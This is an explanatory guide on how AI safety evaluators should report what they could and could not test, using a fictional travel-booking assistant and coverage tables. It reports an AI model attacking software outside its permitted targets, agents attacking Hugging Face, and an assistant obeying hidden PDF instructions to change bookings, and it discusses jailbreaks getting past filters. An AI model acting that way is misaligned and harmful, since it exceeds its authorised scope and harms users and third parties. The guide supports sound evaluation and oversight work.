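# Stating what an AI safety evaluation could not test

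## Why "no problems found" can mean several different things

An AI safety evaluation is a test or series of tests to find out whether an AI system can cause harm and how readily it does so. The testers may work for the system's developer or for an outside organisation. They write up their results in a report, which the developer may rely on when deciding whether to release the system. Suppose a report on an office assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages contains the sentence "no unsafe behaviour was found in the email tool".

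At least four situations would make "no problems found" true in a test of an assistant that can send email. The testers may have spent days trying to get the assistant to email private files to a stranger, and failed every time. They may have asked for a login to the email tool and never received one. They may have had the login and never tried the tool. Or the assistant may have said it had sent a private file, but the test records do not show whether any email left the system, so the testers could not confirm it. A reader cannot tell these situations apart because the phrase leaves out who did the testing, how many attempts they made and what would have counted as unsafe.

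### The system and the test

The assistant is built around a language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The developer adds standing instructions, tools, stored memory, filters, and the software that connects them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls that connecting software a harness or scaffold. It points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent", meaning a model that pursues a task through repeated use of tools, is evaluating the harness and the model together. A good result for the model alone therefore does not carry over to the assistant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component in isolation and treating the result as a judgement on the whole.

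A surface is any part of a system through which a tester can reach its behaviour, or through which that behaviour takes effect. Surfaces include the chat window, the API (the interface other programs use to send requests), each tool, the stored memory and any safety filter. The email tool is a surface in both senses, since incoming mail gives the model text to read and outgoing mail affects the outside world.

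The model cannot send an email by itself. It writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and the email's recipient, subject and body. The harness reads the call and passes it to the mail program, which tries to send the email. The harness then gives the model a short result, perhaps the word "sent", and the model uses it to write its reply to the user. Between any of these steps, the developer may have placed a safety filter, which is separate software that inspects text or actions and can stop them.

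Filters make a good result harder to interpret. If the model tried to forward a confidential file and a filter caught it, the system behaved safely even though the model did not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. The guidance mainly covers automated capability tests and leaves out red-teaming, but this advice applies just as well there.

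A run is one execution of a test, from the first input to the last output. Other documents usually call this a "trial", and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reserves "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations. A session is a stretch of conversation in which the model still has the earlier messages. A fresh session is a new run that carries over no earlier conversation. The assistant may still have a note in its stored memory or a draft in the mailbox, so testers have to state separately whether they reset those. A rerun repeats a test with the same recorded inputs and settings. A transcript records the messages in one run, the tool calls with their displayed results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

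The imagined sentence would mean different things in an audit and in a red-team exercise. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and try to "break" a system's guardrails, as the Georgetown research centre CSET describes it, though CSET notes that people now use the term "red-teaming" in various senses. An auditor who writes that no unsafe behaviour came to light in the email tool may have read the developer's own test records and never opened the tool, while a red-teamer who writes the same thing may mean that every attack failed.

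### What each situation entitles a reader to believe

A *finding* is a behaviour that the testers observed and can support with evidence. The imagined report has no findings for the email tool, and each of the four situations that could explain this has a different status.

If the testers tried the tool a stated number of times and the behaviour they were looking for did not appear, the tool's status is *exercised without a finding*. This is the only one of the four statuses that gives the reader evidence of good conduct. The reader may believe that this version of the assistant, under these settings and against these attempts, did not mail out private files. Whether the reader can conclude more depends on the attempts. Anthropic stresses that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so one clean run is weak evidence. A hundred clean runs with a clumsy prompt are also weak evidence.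 The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a prompt which works badly on a given model reveals little about what that model could do under a better one.

The result also covers only the behaviour the testers had in mind. Watching for leaked files does not check whether the assistant will send a forged invoice, which is why the same guidance asks evaluators to define precisely what they measure and to acknowledge what they leave out. Even a well-defined result may not apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Results can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and the conditions under which they hold, because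 a change to the model or to the software around it can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

The email tool is *blocked* if the testers tried or asked to test it and something outside their control, such as missing credentials, prevented them. Readers should then keep whatever view of the tool they had before reading the report. More time won't help the testers unless they also get access.

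According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations of the most advanced models have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems. The paper proposes giving independent evaluators access to systems, staff and nonpublic information comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work. A developer who will not go that far may instead offer an attestation, which is a formal statement that, for example, the email tool rejects all recipients outside the company. Testers can include the attestation in their report if they say they have not verified it.

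A tool that the testers could have tested but did not is *untested*. The reader knows as little about its behaviour as in the blocked case, but here more days, more staff or different priorities could fill the gap. Testers will always have to leave some surfaces out, but they need not choose them arbitrarily. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a paper in which its French counterpart, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, compute, access or expertise to determine first what is relevant to the decision at hand.

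Telling *blocked* from *untested* takes some judgement. Testers who lacked a login and never asked for one left the tool untested, because asking was up to them. Testers who had a working login but too few days to use it are harder to place. They may not have chosen the deadline, but they did choose how to spend the days they had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that in such arrangements the companies "have all the bargaining power". *Untested* seems the better label, since more time would close the gap, and the testers can add who set the deadline. The deadline is a scope limitation, meaning any limit on the work, imposed or chosen, that narrows what the report may conclude.

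Even a careful reader cannot answer some other questions from the recorded exchanges. Their status is *not determinable from transcripts*. The transcript of the email test may contain a tool call addressed to a stranger, the displayed result "sent", and a confirmation to the user. The reader can conclude from this that the model asked for the message to be sent, but not that it was sent. The harness may have been running a dummy mail program that returns "sent" for everything, or the mail server may have rejected the message a second later. The model may also report a failure when the message was in fact sent.

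Anthropic makes the same distinction between a transcript and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment at the end of a trial. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the email tool, testers could check the outcome in the mail server's log or in a receiving mailbox they control. They need this other kind of evidence because more runs recorded in the same way would leave the same gap.

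Unlike *blocked* and *untested*, which apply to a whole surface, this status applies to a single question. The testers may have tested the email tool fifty times and established that the model never asked to send a private file, but still not know whether the harmless messages it wrote ever arrived. A report that gives the tool a single overall mark omits one of these two facts.

### Why a release decision depends on the difference

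Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model. Labeling a tool "blocked" rather than "untested" doesn't help the person making that decision estimate how likely the tool is to leak files, because in both cases nobody knows how the tool behaves. For that estimate, they could rightly object that the distinction is only bookkeeping.

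The label affects what happens next and who has to do it. Only someone who controls the credentials, usually the developer, can unblock a tool. An untested tool requires a longer schedule or a change of priorities, which the testers can sometimes arrange among themselves. If the transcripts leave a question open, somebody has to connect a log or set up a mailbox before the next run, because the evidence may no longer exist afterwards. A developer who mistakes one case for another will choose the wrong fix, for instance by granting two extra weeks to testers who still cannot log in.

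If there is no time for any of these remedies before the planned release date, the developer can delay, ship the assistant with the email tool switched off, or ship it complete and knowingly accept the risk. Someone who has read "no unsafe behaviour was found" as a clean test result will not see that there is a choice to make. CSET similarly warns that overstating evaluation results can lead to misinformed decisions that don't reflect what the system can really do.

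Readers cannot count on evaluators to say which meaning applies. Evaluators told NPR that the field has no standards for what information its reports include or leave out, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted minimum operating conditions for their work. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about AI systems rarely makes clear the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

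### Where the statuses come from

The five statuses are a working scheme that draws on established practice in several fields, not an official standard. A careful team could choose somewhat different categories.

Their closest equivalent comes from testing websites for accessibility to disabled users. *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, a vocabulary for test results, has five outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. W3C, which develops technical standards for the web, published it as a Working Group Note, which ranks below a W3C Recommendation. A blocked test has no separate outcome and would have to go under "untested", though users may define further kinds of "not tested". "Passed" would also overstate the email tool's result. A tester can establish whether an image on a web page has a text description, but a failed attack on the assistant doesn't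 show what the next attack will do.

Computer security has a similar practice. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner*, a page from a product manual, lists separate results for a check that broke down, a rule with no check behind it, and a characteristic that the scanner could not find. The scanner uses checklists in a format defined by the US standards institute NIST in its *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*. The specification requires test results to include one record for every rule selected for the test, so no selected rule can go unreported. A coverage table applies the same principle to an AI evaluation. It lists every surface in scope with its status, evidence and reason, including the email tool even if nobody managed to log in.

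## Listing the parts of the system and giving each a status

Testers who list a system's surfaces after they finish testing tend to include only the ones they remember testing, so every row of the coverage table has a result and the gaps don't show. If they write the list before they start, a reader can see that they tested, for example, only six of twelve surfaces.

This example uses a fictional company and made-up numbers to show the steps. A travel company is about to release a booking assistant built on a model rented from a vendor. Customers can ask the assistant for flights and hotels, upload documents such as an old itinerary, and request refunds. Two outside testers have ten working days to check whether the assistant discloses one customer's data to another or takes an action that the customer did not authorise.

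### Writing the list before testing starts

The testers can begin with the harness's configuration, which names every tool the model may call, and with the developer's diagram of the system. They should also use the product as a customer would, because documentation goes out of date. They can also ask the engineers what can add text to the model's input and what the model can affect outside the conversation. For the travel assistant, the inputs include uploaded documents and booking searches, which return hotel descriptions written by strangers. The things it can affect include emails, payments, refunds and stored customer data.

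A surface can be something other than software, such as use in a particular language. The assistant answers in French as well as English, and its training or filters may work less well in French, so French-language use gets its own line in the list.

How finely to divide the list is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable rule is to list two surfaces separately whenever the assistant could plausibly behave differently in them. Testers often treat the chat window and the API as one surface because both use the same model, and then report API results as if they applied to the product.

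*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, August 2026) checked that shortcut. The researchers put the same 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's public web page and through OpenAI's API. Of these questions, 198 came from BBQ, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key) for social bias, and 203 came from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. The researchers asked every question through each interface three times with web search off and three times with it on, collecting 4,812 responses within one week. They did not try to match the hidden instructions or settings, because they wanted to compare the interfaces as deployed.

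With search off, the chat page scored lower than the API on both benchmarks, with 79.1% against 81.9% on BBQ and 85.9% against 88.5% on SafetyBench. Only the SafetyBench gap was statistically significant. Encarnación and colleagues describe it as chat answers being "roughly half as likely" to be correct, but that phrase is based on a ratio of odds, and the accuracies differ by 2.6 percentage points.

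Their comparison with ordinary run-to-run variation is more persuasive, because two identical interfaces would also disagree now and then. On BBQ without search, two API runs of the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time and two chat runs 10.0%, while an API run and a chat run disagreed 13.0% of the time. The cross-interface rate was the highest of the three on both benchmarks, with and without search. With search on, the two interfaces also relied on different sources, and only about 4% of all the web addresses cited for a question appeared in the answers of both.

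The study covers only one model family, logged-out users and multiple-choice questions, and nobody in it was trying to make the model misbehave. The travel company can't use it to determine whether its mobile app is less safe than its chat window, but the findings are a good reason for testers to list the two on separate lines.

Before testing begins, the testers date the list, send it to the developer and ask whether anything is missing. If they learn of another surface later, they add it with the date it was discovered. The travel assistant's list has eleven surfaces on day one and gains a twelfth on day nine. The report should mention this late addition, since it suggests that there may be other surfaces not yet found.

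The share of surfaces tested is a poor measure of how much risk an evaluation covered. A payment tool can do more harm than a search box, so testing six surfaces out of twelve does not mean testing half the risk. The share also depends on how the testers divided the system. If they split the tested chat window into five topics, their coverage would rise from six out of twelve to ten out of sixteen without any more testing.

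### Four questions for each surface

The testers put four questions to each surface, in this order, and stop as soon as an answer settles the status.

1. Was it in scope? The agreement with the developer usually decides this. Surfaces outside the scope go in a separate list below the table, with the name of whoever excluded them. If the testers asked for a surface and the developer struck it out, it stays in the table as blocked. Otherwise a developer could turn any refusal into a matter of scope.
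2. Could the testers reach it? They should send one harmless request to every surface on the first day, while there is still time to ask for a missing login. A surface they cannot reach is blocked, or untested if they never tried or asked.
3. Did they exercise it? This means making attempts aimed at the behaviour they are looking for. The travel assistant calls its booking search in almost every conversation, but those calls don't test the search until somebody plants a misleading instruction in the results. A surface that the testers could reach and did not exercise is untested.
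4. Could they observe the outcome? If so, the surface has a finding or counts as exercised without one. If not, whether the behaviour occurred is not determinable from transcripts.

Each status then needs evidence and, where something is missing, a reason. A finding needs the transcripts and whatever shows the effect, such as a changed entry in the booking database. For a surface exercised without a finding, the testers give the number of runs, the prompts, the settings and the version of the system. How much that number of runs proves belongs in the discussion of reruns. A blocked surface needs the date of the request and the reply. If a question is not determinable from transcripts, the testers name the evidence that would settle it. An untested surface has no evidence, so the testers can give only the reason it was not tested.

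It is best to write the reason down the same day. Testers who reconstruct it weeks later tend to make it sound better than it was, for example by replacing "we forgot" with "we gave it a lower priority".

### The precedent in software testing

Software teams have kept records like these for decades. They usually list test cases, each a single check with a known correct result, and commonly mark each one as passed, failed, blocked or not run. "Not run" corresponds to *untested*. "Blocked" usually means that something else has to work first, as when a broken login page prevents a tester from reaching the checkout. The tester's colleagues can often repair the page, but outside testers of an AI system usually have to wait for another organisation to fix the problem.

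A test case is also much smaller than a surface. A team can run all forty of its cases for a checkout page and report that it ran them all, but a chat window has no such complete set because the next customer may type anything.

The formal documents go back to IEEE 829, a standard for test documentation from the engineers' professional body IEEE. It dates from 1983, and IEEE (1998) replaced it with a new version. According to the University of Otago's *IEEE Software Test Documentation, a summary*, testers following the new version use the test plan to name the features they will leave out and explain why. After testing, they write a summary report that covers any departures from the plan and what they did not test well enough, again with reasons. Software Quality Engineering (2001) based a template on the same version and asks testers to list the omitted features in terms a user would recognise.

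Under the first edition of the successor standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2013), testers write a "test completion report". They describe constraints on the testing, deviations from the plan, how far they met their criteria for finishing, what blocked progress, and the risks that remain. The report has no separate heading for insufficiently tested features. Such a feature would appear as an unmet criterion only if the plan included a criterion for it.

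The clause on blocked progress has a similar weakness. It covers obstacles that were resolved, and their solutions. The 2013 wording puts unresolved obstacles in the interim status report. One that lasted to the end of testing would have to appear in the final report as a deviation or a remaining risk. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2021), still has headings for deviations from planned testing and for factors blocking progress.

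A deviation presupposes a plan, so AI testers who adopt these headings without first listing the system's surfaces could truthfully report no deviations. Testers should also restore the older question about what they did not test well enough, because the newer headings don't guarantee an answer to it.

### Partly tested surfaces and combinations

Most surfaces are only partly tested. The travel testers upload PDF files with hidden instructions in forty runs, and in seven the assistant obeys the instructions and changes a booking. They never try spreadsheets. They still list "Uploaded documents" as a finding, because one well-supported observation is enough, and add the note "PDF files only" so the developer knows to check any repair in other formats too.

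The same omission would matter more if testing with PDFs had produced no finding. Readers could then take "Uploaded documents: exercised without a finding" to include spreadsheets, which nobody had tried, so the testers should split the line and mark spreadsheets as untested.

The refund tool is slightly harder to classify. The testers make fifty attempts to obtain a refund that the customer is not owed, and no improper request appears in the company's refund log. The payment sandbox, a copy of the payment system that moves no real money, is down, but this does not weaken their result because no improper request reached the payment stage. The outage does prevent them from checking whether a legitimate refund reaches the right account, so that check belongs with the payment sandbox as blocked.

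Sometimes testers can reach a part of the system only in a test copy. An older report template from the US Department of Justice includes an assessment of how the test environment differed from the operational one and what effect this may have had. In a coverage table, a few words in the notes column are usually enough to describe the difference and its possible effect.

Combinations are harder because twelve surfaces make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and results from separate tests do not simply add up. In Encarnación and colleagues' SafetyBench figures, turning on web search lowered the API's accuracy by 7.9 points, from 88.5% to 80.6%. The chat page scored 84.4% with search, not the 78.0% that the same loss would have predicted. It was therefore less accurate than the API without search but more accurate with it. On BBQ, search did not change which interface was more accurate.

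Since testers can try only a few combinations, they should prefer those that connect a stranger's text to an action with consequences. In the travel assistant, one such combination is an uploaded document and the email tool, because a PDF could contain hidden instructions to send the customer's itinerary to an outside address. The testers know that the assistant sometimes obeys hidden text, but they have no login for the email tool, so they cannot find out whether the assistant would obey these instructions.

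A pair of parts is blocked if either part is blocked, and untested if the testers exercised the two parts only separately. The few pairs that matter most can have their own lines under the main table.

### Surfaces that nobody tested

SWEBOK, a guide to the body of knowledge in software engineering, describes testing as a trade-off between limited resources and "inherently unlimited test requirements". That trade-off explains why some parts of a system go untested, but a reader may still need to know why the testers left out a particular part. NHS Wales' *Summary of testing*, a page for the health service's software testers, says it is essential to record anything untested and the reason, such as a shortage of test devices.

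When part of a system goes untested in an AI evaluation, it will usually be because the evaluators lacked time, judged the risk to be low, overlooked the part, or discovered it late. The reader should respond differently to each reason.

The travel testers did not test the voice interface because they ran out of time. They had set aside the last two days for it but spent them confirming the finding about uploaded documents. That was probably the right decision. The report should still say what took the time, who set the deadline and how many more days the voice tests would need, so that someone at the company can decide whether to pay for them.

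The testers leave out the mobile app because they judge the risk to be low, arguing that the app passes a customer's messages to the same harness as the chat window. An engineer at the company may know of a difference that matters, perhaps that the app adds the customer's location or its own standing instructions. The testers therefore have to print their argument along with their judgment, so that somebody can correct it. They could also have checked the argument with little effort by entering twenty of the chat-window prompts into the app.

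An overlooked surface was in the materials from the start, but nobody noticed it. If testers call it low risk, they report a judgement nobody made and hide a useful warning, because a team that missed one surface may have missed others. The travel report lists no overlooked surfaces, though there may be some the testers still haven't noticed.

On the ninth day, an engineer mentions that the assistant also runs scheduled jobs every night, looking for lower fares and rebooking customers who have opted in. The diagram the company supplied did not show these jobs, so the testers could hardly have planned for them. The company should now check what else the diagram omits. The scheduled jobs are arguably the most worrying of the three untested surfaces, because the assistant changes bookings while no customer is watching.

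INESIA's advice to start from the decision at hand helps testers choose which parts to leave untested. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should be clear about which results would change the next step. If even the worst plausible result on a surface would not change the release plan, testers can postpone testing that surface. INESIA also recommends starting with light tests, which quickly show whether there is anything to pursue.

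To estimate the worst plausible result, testers can ask how much harm the surface allows, whether anyone could undo that harm, who can feed text into the surface and how many people use it. They should also consider how closely the surface resembles something they have already tested, though the API results suggest they shouldn't rely on resemblance alone. If the travel testers had known about the nightly jobs on the first day, they should probably have tested those jobs in the time they spent on booking search.

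Convenience often determines which parts of a system get tested. Encarnación and colleagues could query the API with an ordinary script, but for the chat page they needed automated browser sessions, rotating network addresses and deliberate delays. They argue that researchers overlook interfaces that are hard to study and let the easier ones stand in for them. Testers who skip a part because it is awkward to test should give the specific reason. "Each voice run takes twenty minutes by hand" is more useful than "insufficient time" because the developer can see from it that a test interface would help.

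### Gaps inside a surface that the testers did exercise

Even a surface tested with hundreds of runs has unexplored parts, because nobody can list every situation a model might meet. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues acknowledge this in a September 2026 UK AISI report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They placed OpenAI's model in simulated cybersecurity exercises with a defined set of permitted targets to see whether it would attack anything else, in particular by slipping malicious code into open-source software that other people rely on. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

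GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a project outside the permitted targets in 29% of the runs. Souly and colleagues name coverage as a main remaining limitation. They tested a limited number of scenarios, and models may take similar actions in others. They also looked for "a very specific type of undesired behaviour", so they consider it very unlikely that they found every relevant form.

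Narrow coverage does not weaken the finding that the model did these things in the simulation. The report does not mention other kinds of misconduct, but that does not show the model would avoid them, so a coverage table has to come with a list of the behaviours the testers looked for.

When an analysis uses only the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, Souly and colleagues also say so next to the result. When they added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Both figures come from those ten scenarios, so neither is an estimate for the full hundred. They also report that some runs used up their budget while the model was still at an early stage of an attack, so 29% is a lower bound for that set-up.

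Souly and colleagues ran no evaluations with OpenAI's filters on, though they think it likely that the filters would have stopped much of what they saw. In a coverage table, the model with its filters active would be *untested*, and their expectation would go in the notes as a judgement.

### The travel assistant's table

The testers looked for disclosure of another customer's data and actions the customer had not authorised. "Day" refers to the ten working days of the invented evaluation.

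| Surface | Status | Evidence | Reason or note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Finding | Assistant disclosed another customer's itinerary in 4 of 60 runs | English only |
| Uploaded documents | Finding | Assistant obeyed hidden text and changed a booking in 7 of 40 runs; booking database confirms the changes | PDF files only |
| Refund tool | Exercised without a finding | 50 attempts to obtain an undue refund; no improper request in the refund log | For the payment itself, see payment sandbox |
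| Booking search | Exercised without a finding | 30 runs with instructions planted in hotel descriptions; no unauthorised booking in the database | Test copy of the search service |
| French-language use | Exercised without a finding | 20 runs of the chat-window prompts in French; no disclosure | Too few runs for a comparison with English |
| Email tool | Blocked | Requests for a login on days 1 and 4; no login arrived | No credentials |
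| Payment sandbox | Blocked | Failed connections on days 2, 5 and 8 | Sandbox down |
| Model behind the vendor's input filter | Blocked | Written request on day 1 to switch the filter off; vendor declined on day 3 | Testers saw the model's behaviour only on text that passed the filter |
| Voice | Untested | None | Lack of time: the two days went to confirming the uploaded-documents finding |
| Mobile app | Untested | None | Judged low risk: testers assumed, without checking, that it shares the chat window's harness |
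| Scheduled jobs | Untested | None | Found late: missing from the company's diagram, first mentioned on day 9 |
| Stored customer data | Not determinable from transcripts | 15 deletion requests; the tool returned "deleted" each time | Open question: did the data leave the database? Testers need access to the database |

The last line gives the status of a question rather than of a part of the system. The testers did use the deletion function, but they only wanted to know whether the data was gone, and the word "deleted" on the screen doesn't prove that it was. If they had also tried to make the assistant read out another customer's stored data, that attempt would need its own line and status.

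The assistant did better in French than in English, but the difference probably means little. If it disclosed itineraries in French at the English rate of 4 in 60, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing no disclosures in twenty runs.

Because of the vendor's filter, the travel testers have the opposite gap from the one in the GPT-6 Astra report. They know something about the filtered system but not how the model would respond to text that the filter stops, which matters if an attacker finds a wording that gets past the filter.

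The testers add one pair below the table, uploaded documents with the email tool, and mark it as blocked. A product manager who read only the table's twelve lines would see a finding on one line and a missing login on another, and might not realise that hidden text in a PDF could lead to an email being sent.

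## Reporting what the testers were prevented from testing

The travel assistant's table has three blocked lines. The travel company could unblock one by sending a login for the email tool. To unblock the other two, whoever runs the payment sandbox would have to repair it, and the vendor would have to reverse its decision about the input filter. A reader who sees only "blocked" cannot tell whom to ask, so the testers should keep a short record for each blocked line.

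The record should state what the testers requested or attempted, when, who or what stopped them, what would lift the block, and which conclusion the block weakens. The first three are usually in the testers' correspondence already. The last takes more thought and matters most to the reader. Without the email login, the testers cannot say whether a customer's itinerary could leave by email, but the results of their fifty refund attempts are unaffected. Hurried readers will skip a general remark about "limited access" at the front of the report, and cautious readers will trust every result a little less because the remark doesn't identify which ones are affected.

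### Common causes and what to record

The table gives a sample record for each of eight causes. The first three come from the travel evaluation, and the other five are variations that did not happen in it.

| Cause | Request or attempt | Who or what stopped it | What would lift it | Conclusion it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing credentials | Asked for an email login on days 1 and 4 | No login arrived; company gave no reason | A working test login | Whether hidden text in a PDF can make the assistant email an itinerary to a stranger |
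| Broken environment | Tried to connect to the payment sandbox on days 2, 5 and 8 | Sandbox down | A repair | Whether a legitimate refund reaches the right account |
| Safety filter | Asked on day 1 for tests without the input filter | Vendor declined on day 3 | A test connection without the filter | How the model responds to text that the filter stops |
| Access never granted | Asked on day 1 for complaints from an earlier staff trial | Company declined on day 2 | The complaints, without names | Whether the failures also occur in ordinary use |
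| Contract scope | Asked before signing to include the version for partner hotels | Company struck it out of the contract | A wider contract | Any statement about "the assistant" in general |
| Rate limit | Planned 200 runs in French on day 6 and completed 20 | Vendor's cap on requests | A higher cap or more days | Whether rare disclosures occur in French |
| Legal or safety bar | Asked on day 1 to use real customer records | Company's privacy officer refused | Permission, or realistic invented records | Whether results from tidy test records carry over to real ones |
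| Redaction | Delivered a draft with full transcripts on day 10 | Company removed the transcripts before publication | Company's consent | The finding stands, but outside readers cannot check it |

When credentials never arrive, the situation can look the same to testers whether or not the company had agreed to provide access. If the company agreed and then stopped replying, the testers should report that, with the dates. Writing "the company refused" would claim a decision that perhaps nobody made, and writing "administrative delay" would excuse the company without evidence.

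Sometimes the login arrives on the last afternoon. By then the testers lack time rather than access, so the tool's entry in the report changes to "untested". They should keep the dates they requested and received the login in the notes, or they will appear to have neglected a tool they spent nine days asking for.

Testers should mark any surface that the company struck from the contract as blocked, and they should also name any company claims that were outside the scope of their work. In its report on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) stated that confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was out of scope. Without such a statement, readers can mistake two reports on the same event for independent confirmation of each other.

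A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, seldom blocks a surface completely. The testers get some runs, so they report the surface as exercised and record the missing runs as blocked. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that rate limits may prevent statistically significant results. If the assistant disclosed data in one run out of 50 on average, 200 independent runs would have about a 98% chance of showing a disclosure at least once, compared with about 33% for 20 runs.

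If a legal or safety restriction prevented a test, the testers should cite the rule or the person who applied it, because "for legal reasons" can cover almost anything. If the testers themselves decided, even rightly, that a test was too dangerous to run, they should report the surface as untested rather than barred, and give the danger as the reason.

Testers can sometimes get around a block with much less than full access. Charnock and colleagues list ways in which other industries let outsiders see sensitive material, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and on-site rooms for reading documents. The travel company could let a tester watch while an engineer sends ten test emails. This would be weaker evidence than the testers' own attempts, because the company would control the set-up, but it would still show whether the tool accepts an outside address. If the testers proposed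 an arrangement like this and the company refused, the record should include that too.

### A filter that stops the tester's prompt

The vendor's input filter checks each message before it can reach the model. When the filter blocks a message, the model never receives it, and any reply on the screen comes from the filter or the harness. In a refusal, the model receives the message and writes an answer declining the request. A customer may see the same polite apology in both cases.

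Suppose the testers send 40 additional requests for other customers' itineraries. The filter stops 31 of them, and the model refuses all nine that reach it. The system as a whole discloses nothing in 40 attempts, but only nine of those attempts test the model. A tester who sees 40 apologies could easily write, incorrectly, that the model refused 40 times.

The nine refusals are a test result showing that the model declined these requests, in this wording and under these settings. If the testers were looking for disclosures, they can count the nine runs as exercised without a finding. The 31 stopped messages are evidence about the filter in those attempts, but testing of the model behind it remains blocked for that text.

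Refusals on the nine requests that passed the filter don't show that the model would refuse the 31 that were blocked, even if those were more blatant. The nine are not a random sample. They passed because they lacked whatever the filter looks for, which may include wording that has worked on models before. The filter's makers would have good reason to include known jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get a model to drop its restrictions. The model could therefore be weakest on exactly the text that the testers cannot get to it. It could also be robust there, and the forty runs are not enough to tell.

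A filter on the model's output creates a different problem, because the model has already answered by the time the filter acts. The blocked answer may have been a refusal that happened to contain a forbidden word, or another customer's complete itinerary. If the filter's log shows the itinerary, the testers can report both that the model produced it and that the filter blocked it. Without the log, they know only that nothing reached the user.

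To tell these cases apart, testers need more than the chat text. Before the first run, they can ask the developer to mark every filter stop with its own error code and to keep the filter's logs. It also helps to record how much text the model produced, since a count of zero suggests that the model never answered. Charnock and colleagues point out that access to a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning before an answer, can help distinguish a refusal from a true limit of ability. This reasoning would also be evidence that the prompt got past the input filter. When testers have none of this information, they cannot determine from transcripts what stopped the prompt, and can report only that the system as a whole did not comply.

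Testers can learn directly from a refusal whether an assistant will disclose data when asked, but they learn almost nothing about whether a model can write working attack code, because a capable model may also refuse. For questions about ability, Charnock and colleagues suggest querying "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse, with the filters disabled.

Developers sometimes provide such versions. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied for its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and raw chain of thought. Readers can work out from such a list which obstacles the evaluators did not face.

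Testers may also face the opposite gap, where they can examine a model but not the safeguards it will be released with. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final safeguard configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed that this configuration stopped all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. A coverage table would mark the final configuration as blocked and list OpenAI's statement beside it as an attestation. Transformer concludes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.5 is safe to release. The gap supports a narrower conclusion, that no AISI test backs OpenAI's claim about the final safeguards, but even that may be serious enough to affect a decision about cyber misuse.

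### What each level of access leaves out of reach

Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, found no common framework for describing how much access outside evaluators receive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying the details. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it, and time.

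With *black-box* access, evaluators can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. *White-box* access is full access to the model, including its activations (the values computed inside the network), its gradients (which indicate how small changes would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). The company can also give evaluators information about training data, deployment settings, its own test results and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators may get no time before release or more than twenty business days. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

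Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what a developer gave the evaluators. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify and how far it depends on what the company says. The last column of the table below mostly follows from the definitions.

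| Level | What it involves | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | The model's internals, and most of what the company knows about its training and safeguards |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Full internals, fine-tuning and some company information |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Matters beyond the model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether staff follow the company's safety policy |
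| AAL-1 | The peak of practice in January 2026; relies heavily on information from the company | Most conclusions about the company as a whole |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information, less reliance on company statements, a broader look at company risks | Assurance that the company has not seriously deceived the auditors |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage; not yet feasible | The same assurance against deception, which only the top level offers |
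| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception; not yet feasible | Minor deception, and changes after the audit |

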